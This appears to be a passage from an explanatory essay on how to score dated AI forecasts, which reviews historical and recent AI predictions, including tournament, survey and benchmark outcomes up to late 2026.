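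Mowshowitz thought the group and others should have changed their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. If the forecasters expected it to confirm the companies' accounts, they should have changed their dates before reading it. Judging by their August figures, they didn't expect that. Kokotajlo had assumed only half the coding speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Whether that discount was too large depends on how far METR's estimate can be trusted.

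## Scoring forecasts that carry a date

Only events can show whether a forecaster's dates were accurate, however sensibly she revises them. Once a deadline passes, anyone can easily score the probability she gave. Deciding which forecasts to count and how much a score proves is harder, and some common ways of choosing forecasts favour one kind of forecaster over another.

### Two scores for one event

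The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose one person gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 40%, and it doesn't arrive. On this forecast, the first person scores 0.9², or 0.81, and the second scores 0.4², or 0.16.

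The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so a perfect score is zero. Some authors drop the minus sign, which makes lower scores better. The milestone did not arrive, an outcome to which the first person had given 10% and the second 60%, so they score −2.30 and −0.51. The difference of 1.79 is the logarithm of 6, because the second person thought this outcome six times as likely as the first did. A reader who had trusted them equally, and was sure that one of the two probabilities was right, should now favour the second person by six to one.

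Both scores are proper, which means a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. If the Brier score didn't square the errors, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best by pretending to be certain.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when someone is confident and wrong. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Someone who said 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, therefore recommend the logarithmic score for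 catastrophes, where dismissing a small risk can do great harm.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster who spreads her probability over many years has in effect made a forecast for every possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − O(s))² ds

F(s) is the probability she gave to the event happening by date s, and O(s) is 0 before the event happens and 1 afterwards. A lower score is again better.

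The forecaster in the opening section gave her milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then 26%, 39%, 50%, 58% and 64% by the end of each following year. Suppose it arrives during 2029. Using only the year-ends, her squared gaps are 0.01 for 2027 and 0.07 for 2028, then 0.37, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 for 2029 through 2032. They add up to 1.01.

The sum needs a cut-off date because, if she thinks the milestone may never arrive, her cumulative probability never reaches 100% and every further year adds a small penalty. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, explain how to stop at a cut-off date and keep the score proper for the period before it. The table compares her with two other forecasters, using a cut-off at the end of 2032.

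| Forecast | Score if the milestone arrives during 2029 | Score if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution from the opening section | 1.01 | 1.23 |
| Certain that it arrives during 2028 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| A sceptic who gives 3% by the end of 2027 and adds 3 points a year | 3.00 | 0.08 |

A person who is certain of one year loses one point for every year of error. That forecast scores better than the wider distribution only if it is right to within a year.

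Many forecasters publish only a median date. Judges can score it by treating any date after the cut-off, whether forecast or actual, as the cut-off itself, then counting the years between the forecast and actual dates. If the milestone hasn't arrived by a cut-off at the end of 2028, a median of the end of 2027 is one year off, while medians of 2030 and 2050 are both zero years off because nothing has happened yet to show which is more accurate. Taggart and colleagues prove that no comparable method exists for average dates, which is another reason to ask forecasters for a median.

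### What ten forecasts can show

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true only half the time will see seven or more out of ten come true about 17% of the time. So ten results can make the better forecaster look worse. With a hundred independent forecasts, the calibrated forecaster would see fifty or fewer come true less than once in ten thousand attempts.

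AI questions are rarely independent, because one advance can settle many of them at once. Suppose AI progress over the next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the ten events has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. The forecaster is right to say 70% each time, but her chance of getting five or fewer right is 31%, compared with 15% if the events were independent. Adding questions about the same year helps less than it seems to, because their outcomes all depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

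Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions asking whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have had about a 2.5% chance. Dillon still called it weak evidence that forecasters expected too much, because a single slowdown could have affected many of the questions.

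A score also depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can get a Brier score near zero by giving 1% to events that nobody expects. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) therefore recommends comparing forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions.

### Forecasts that are still open

A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2030 can come true in 2027, but it can't fail until 2030 is over. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, with a constant hazard rate. If she is perfectly calibrated, about 29 will have happened by the end of 2028, giving her 29 hits and no misses. Someone who predicted that none of them would happen will have 29 misses and no hits. By the end of 2030, both forecasters will have about 50 hits and 50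 misses.

Dillon found the same pattern in real forecasts. Of 41 questions asking *when* something would happen, seven had an answer, and in six of those the event had come earlier than forecasters expected. Counting only the answered questions made forecasters look far too cautious about AI, because events that were going to come late had not happened yet. The impression disappeared when Dillon included the open questions. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, but only two had happened (or three, if one disputed question should have counted).

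Counting only claims whose deadlines have passed creates a different bias. At the end of 2027, the count will include one-year predictions but leave out a careful forecast for the 2040s. Suppose twenty people each predict, with 95% confidence, a different surprise for the coming year, and each surprise actually has a 5% chance of happening. On average, one of them will be right and have a nearly perfect Brier score. That person will seem to have a better record than the careful forecaster, who won't have been scored yet.

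A judge can avoid both biases by choosing the cut-off in advance and scoring every forecast, open or settled, on what it implied about the period up to then. Taggart and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated products, all of which would eventually fail. Two of their invented forecasters had the same information, but one consistently expected products to fail too soon. After four months, about 21% had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who erred towards early dates scored better than the other, with 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). When all the products were scored with a six-month cut-off, she did worse, with 0.28 against 0.23. This method can be applied to AI only if forecasters publish their probabilities for the years before their median date, as well as the date itself.

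### Looking only after a disaster

People often go back to old forecasts only when something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the praise for economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and the manslaughter convictions of seismologists after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the seismologists. If the public examines forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, a problem the paper calls the forecaster's dilemma.

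They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large fixed amount to each of those forecasts. The extremist's average error was about four times as large overall (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). This advantage disappeared when outcomes were easy to predict. Dates for new AI abilities are not easy to predict, so the effect matters when judging forecasts of them.

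The remedy is to select forecasts by their stated probabilities instead of by their outcomes. To judge someone who warned of an AI disaster, a reader should collect all the forecasts in which that person gave a disaster a high probability and check how often one followed. Someone who gives a disaster a 90% chance every year for twenty years, when only one occurs, has a Brier score of 0.01 for the year of the disaster but 0.77 over the whole period.

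The same mistake can favour sceptics. A journalist who looks up predictions only when a famous deadline has passed without the predicted event will find that people who always say "not yet" were right. Forecasts of human extinction are an extreme case. Nobody would be left to record a hit, so among the forecasts anyone can score, the one with the lowest probability will always score best.

Even a complete record can depend on one event that didn't happen. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation in a study by Tetlock and colleagues gave nuclear war an average 5% chance within ten years, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. There was no such war, and the specialists had the better Brier score over their 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell from their record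 whether the risk was low or war was avoided by luck.

### From short range to long range

For dates decades away, readers often rely on people who have forecast well over shorter periods, but there is little evidence to support this. Muehlhauser points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, covered only the next one to six months. He searched older long-range exercises for better evidence, but their forecasts were often too vague to judge and seldom included probabilities. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable".

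The most direct evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues, who scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes were no better than others at predicting border changes (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but errors grew about two and a half times as fast for border changes, where expertise did not help even at short range.

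This gives some reason to trust a forecaster's long-range predictions if their short-range predictions on the same subject have been accurate, but the study was small. It included four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI has been changing quickly, so the dates of AI developments may be harder to predict than those the specialists handled well.

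A 2022 forecasting tournament asked the same people about both the near future and risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were. The most accurate forecasters disagree about those risks about as much as everyone else does, so siding with them can't settle the choice between high and low estimates. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range.

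Comparing the accuracy of short and long forecasts is also difficult, because people ask different questions about the distant future. Using data from two forecasting sites, niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* found that forecasts on the same question improved as its answer drew nearer, but that questions with longer ranges were not clearly harder. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which used data from the same sites, found that people overestimated the chance that events would happen, more so at longer ranges. Someone who is well calibrated about next year may therefore still overestimate the chance of an event ten years away.

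A long-range forecast can be checked before its deadline by comparing it with the same person's short-range forecast. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Among Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years, most gave lower chances for longer periods than a constant risk implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, but people also tend to stay too close to the first number they give. Someone who gives an AI milestone a 10% chance by 2031 and only 20% by 2051 should be able to explain why they expect its yearly chance to be lower after 2031.

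## How dated AI predictions made before 2022 turned out

The best-known AI predictions of the twentieth century were decades too early, and people still quote them against anyone who names a year for AGI. But most of them are famous because they failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), for example, includes only predictions that turned out wrong, 29 in all, so it can't show what share of AI predictions fail. Some of the famous ones also look different in context.

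### Chess, radiologists and Go

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, as long as the rules let it compete. Simon had presented the paper on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, the best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline.

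In the same talk, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the full range of problems that human minds had tackled. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes the talk as a prediction of extreme changes within about ten years. That timeframe applies to the chess prediction, but "a visible future" has no date, so nobody can score the broader prediction.

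Simon's other famous prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite it from his 1965 book, which puts the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980, but it failed by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon then listed jobs in which people would keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving machinery and dealing with others face to face. But Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines could do every job, so he could have meant the prediction literally.

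The most extravagant prediction of the period may have been invented. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that three to eight years would bring "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a robot that could barely navigate straight corridors could travel about the Moon for months. But Minsky's undisputed predictions were also bold. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is a vague deadline, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by the end of the century.

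The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges and revising his dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, or arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his date had moved 16 years later. If the chance of success were the same every year, eight years without success would move the expected date only eight years later, so he had probably also decided that the problem was harder than he had thought.

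At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. By 2021, AI had matched specialists in research tests on a few tasks, such as finding cancer in mammograms, but no system could do a radiologist's whole job and hospitals were still hiring. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His longer deadline ran out in late 2026, but people can still argue about whether the forecast came true because he never said what test would show that AI was "better". His advice was riskier than his forecast because radiologists take years to train,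 so a hospital that followed it in 2016 would have been short of staff if the forecast was even a few years out.

Predictions that AI would *not* do something have also failed. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and a fan of the board game Go, as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Hut's hundred-year estimate was about eighty years too long, a much bigger error than Simon and Newell's, although "may" makes it hard to call his claim wrong.

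### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey. This involved some guesswork, because a phrase like "within thirty years" could be a range with a midpoint 15 years away or an end date 30 years away.

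In Armstrong and Sotala's paper, about a third of the predicted dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, including 21 of the 62 attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 attributed to others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. They also found that experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many had to be badly wrong whatever happened.

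The claim about experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for predictions based on "expert authority", and exactly 62 entries had that label. The label seems to have covered experts who gave an opinion without reasons, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts said. An expert who supported a date with a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

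Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecasters' occupations.

| Group | Share of dates 10–25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also found that the groups differ, using a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, though the last figure comes from only six people. This doesn't show that the AGI researchers were more accurate. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

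The cluster of dates about twenty years ahead remains after the correction, at least among researchers and futurists. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to attract attention but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. But a forecaster who gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, could also keep giving a median 20 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* likewise notes that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. This defence was weaker by 2012, because such a forecaster would have said in 1956 that there was only about a one in seven chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI.

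AI Impacts also found a flaw in comparing failed predictions with the full set. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, three of the 10-year predictions have failed, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failed predictions average 17 years and the full set averages 20, even though people made the same predictions every decade. If the failed predictions in the real data look like the full set, later forecasters must have made a smaller share of long predictions than earlier ones, so the resemblance doesn't show that people kept making the same error.

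AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that the predicted dates were a similar number of years away, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The only exception was the six predictions made before 1980, whose dates were all less than the overall median of 30 years away. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. They estimated how long the forecaster would live for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested whether older people predict shorter waits. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically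 zero. The idea came from a study of people who hoped to upload their minds to computers, and the study's data no longer exist. The law may hold for technologies that could save the forecaster's own life, but there is little sign of it in predictions of human-level AI.

### How many people shared the early optimism?

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and tracked down original sources to find out whether early researchers were as optimistic as people now say. He concluded that some expected human-level AI within a few decades, and that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. But later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known predictions, and most early papers gave no dates. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

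Muehlhauser also doubted that the collected predictions represented the field. Of the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version, 46 came from three sources: early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The AI boom of the early 1980s hardly appears in the data. He thinks this is because the boom was mainly about selling "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists' decisions in narrow fields, rather than about human-level AI.

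The review, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also quotes well-informed sceptics. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that he was too pessimistic about computers. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with the sceptics after more than forty hours of study, but might have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen. He admits that this is hard to judge once you know the outcome.

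The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, conducted by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all of them expected it to take more than 20 years, which conflicts with the 27%, but in both accounts most of them did.

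Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the poll's median answer at 50 years, later than in almost all surveys since, which mostly gave 30 to 40. The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have chosen 50. It still had far more respondents than there are other recorded predictions from before 1980. The 27% whose deadlines had passed by 1992 were wrong, and the deadline for those who answered 50 years passed in 2022. The largest group expected more than 50 years and hasn't been proved wrong.

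Michie's poll may differ from the famous predictions partly because people who volunteer a date in public tend to have something exciting to say. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than dates from public statements by similar people. A field's best-known predictions are therefore likely to be earlier than its members' typical views.

### What counts as a successful forecast

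People have made dated predictions about many technologies besides AI. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which about 38% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Kott and Perconti themselves studied 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and gave them an average accuracy of 76%.

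Much of this gap could come from how the two studies defined success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020 anywhere in the developed world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in at least experimental use.

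Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a 1996 forecast that some weapon would exist in 2020 succeeds only if the weapon appears between late 2012 and early 2027. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success and Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. If it appeared in 2024, the verdicts would be reversed. Kott and Perconti's rule also rewards a forecaster for choosing technologies that are nearly ready.

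Kott and Perconti got different figures for the same forecasts and judges depending on how they counted. Ten senior US Army scientists had rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between.

| How success was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasts rated above 0.5 | 73% (59 of 81) |
| Average of all ratings | 76% |
| Forecasts rated 0.5 or higher | 81% (66 of 81) |
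| Forecasts that pointed to a promising direction for research | 89% (72 of 81) |

The last count includes technologies that didn't exist yet but were still attracting research money. By that standard, Simon and Newell's chess prediction would have counted as a success in 1967. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Neither choice is unreasonable, but removing the qualifications turned a forecaster's claim that something was possible into a firm prediction.

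The same problem arises with AI. Future Timeline (2017) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. If a judge thinks its essays were good enough, the forecast was correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, because the ability arrived before the deadline. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, the forecast failed because the window, counted in whole years, ran from 2023 to 2029, and ChatGPT came out a month too early. If the judge thinks AI essays became good enough only with GPT-4 in March 2023, the forecast was correct under both rules. And if 2026 was a median date, the researchers had given even odds that the ability would come sooner, so either verdict is weak evidence about their calibration.

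How accurate a forecast appears also depends on who grades it. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions in a 1999 book by Kurzweil. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Some subjects seem easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about collecting and processing information scored 87% on average, against 65% for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. They cite a study that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. The study's author suggested that the computing forecasts did well because costs had already been falling steadily and performance rising.

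This is encouraging for AI forecasts that extend such trends, but less so for those that depend on a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people can predict the results of steady work fairly well, but not when someone will have an insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that they thought was probably not close to a solution. A forecaster who expects AGI when computers reach a certain speed has to show that AGI doesn't also require such an insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters had skipped this step.

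Kott and Perconti also note that their study didn't count new technologies that nobody had forecast. These misses don't lower any of the percentages above, even though an army can suffer more from failing to foresee a new weapon than from preparing for one that never comes.

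## How forecasts made since 2022 have turned out so far

Recent AI forecasts are easier to judge than older ones because many included probabilities or specified the test score that would settle them. Panels of experts and forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the best-known claims by individuals have mostly given dates that were too early. This contrast is partly real and partly a result of how people chose which forecasts to collect.

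### The 2022 tournament

The earliest large record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had answers by mid-2025. The results showed almost no link between short-range accuracy and views about long-term risk.

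Four of the questions were about AI test results. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
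| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent, but the same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so together they are worth little more as evidence than one question. The experts also did badly, since they thought each result would probably not happen.

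Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The other questions covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green technology, where expecting fast progress was often a mistake. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Both the AI specialists and the climate specialists expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were more accurate.

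Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

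The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. In one of them, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%. If he doesn't, both groups will get nearly perfect Brier scores, so the question will reveal little about which group forecast better.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

LEAP, the panel that began in 2025, asked about newer tests and about money. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. The table also includes the Forecasting Research Institute's exact figures for the time horizon.

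| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
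| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecasts are the easiest to explain. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That would take about 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's first estimate of the rate. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The median expert had in effect extended the older, slower trend, although METR published the faster rate before the survey closed.

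Todd blames his misses on two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast low scores rise when they are growing exponentially. Going from 10% to 20% then takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, but he had been expecting something more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both habits.

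Todd's comparison somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because four of the five questions in the table run to the end of 2026, and forecasts for that date can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and by 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had, so it makes sense that they revised their forecasts more. The public had also underestimated AI, but their average changed by only 0.07.

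### Volunteers who came closer

One group forecast the results of several AI tests well. Epoch AI analysed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people surveyed by AI Digest, a publication that recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were the mostly junior AI professionals described earlier, who expected human-level machines unusually soon.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
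|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
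| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The volunteers' FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, later gave a lower figure for a date one year further off. Some of the volunteers had the benefit of OpenAI's o3 announcement, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The announcement also raised the SWE-bench score to about 72%, but the volunteers' forecast for that benchmark was too high.

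These results don't show that the volunteers are right about 2030. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the test scores slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much the scores have to do with replacing human workers.

The volunteers' revenue forecast was too low mainly because they underestimated growth. The starting figure they were shown was also out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. But even with a better figure for the end of that year, $6.4 billion, the forecast would have been too low. Many volunteers expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

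The volunteers also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

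Forecasts that the wider economy would barely change have held up. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. This is a modest success, since predicting little change in a slow-moving number usually works, as the mechanical rules in the 2022 tournament showed. But the outcome counts against anyone who inferred from the test scores that there would be mass unemployment by 2026.

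### A mathematical problem solved decades early

Forecasters made one of their largest errors about mathematics. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers. The median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven that carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

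The date was about 28 years too late, but a median alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should have been. Someone who gave the event a 50% chance of happening within thirty years, with the same chance each year until it happened, would have given it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026.

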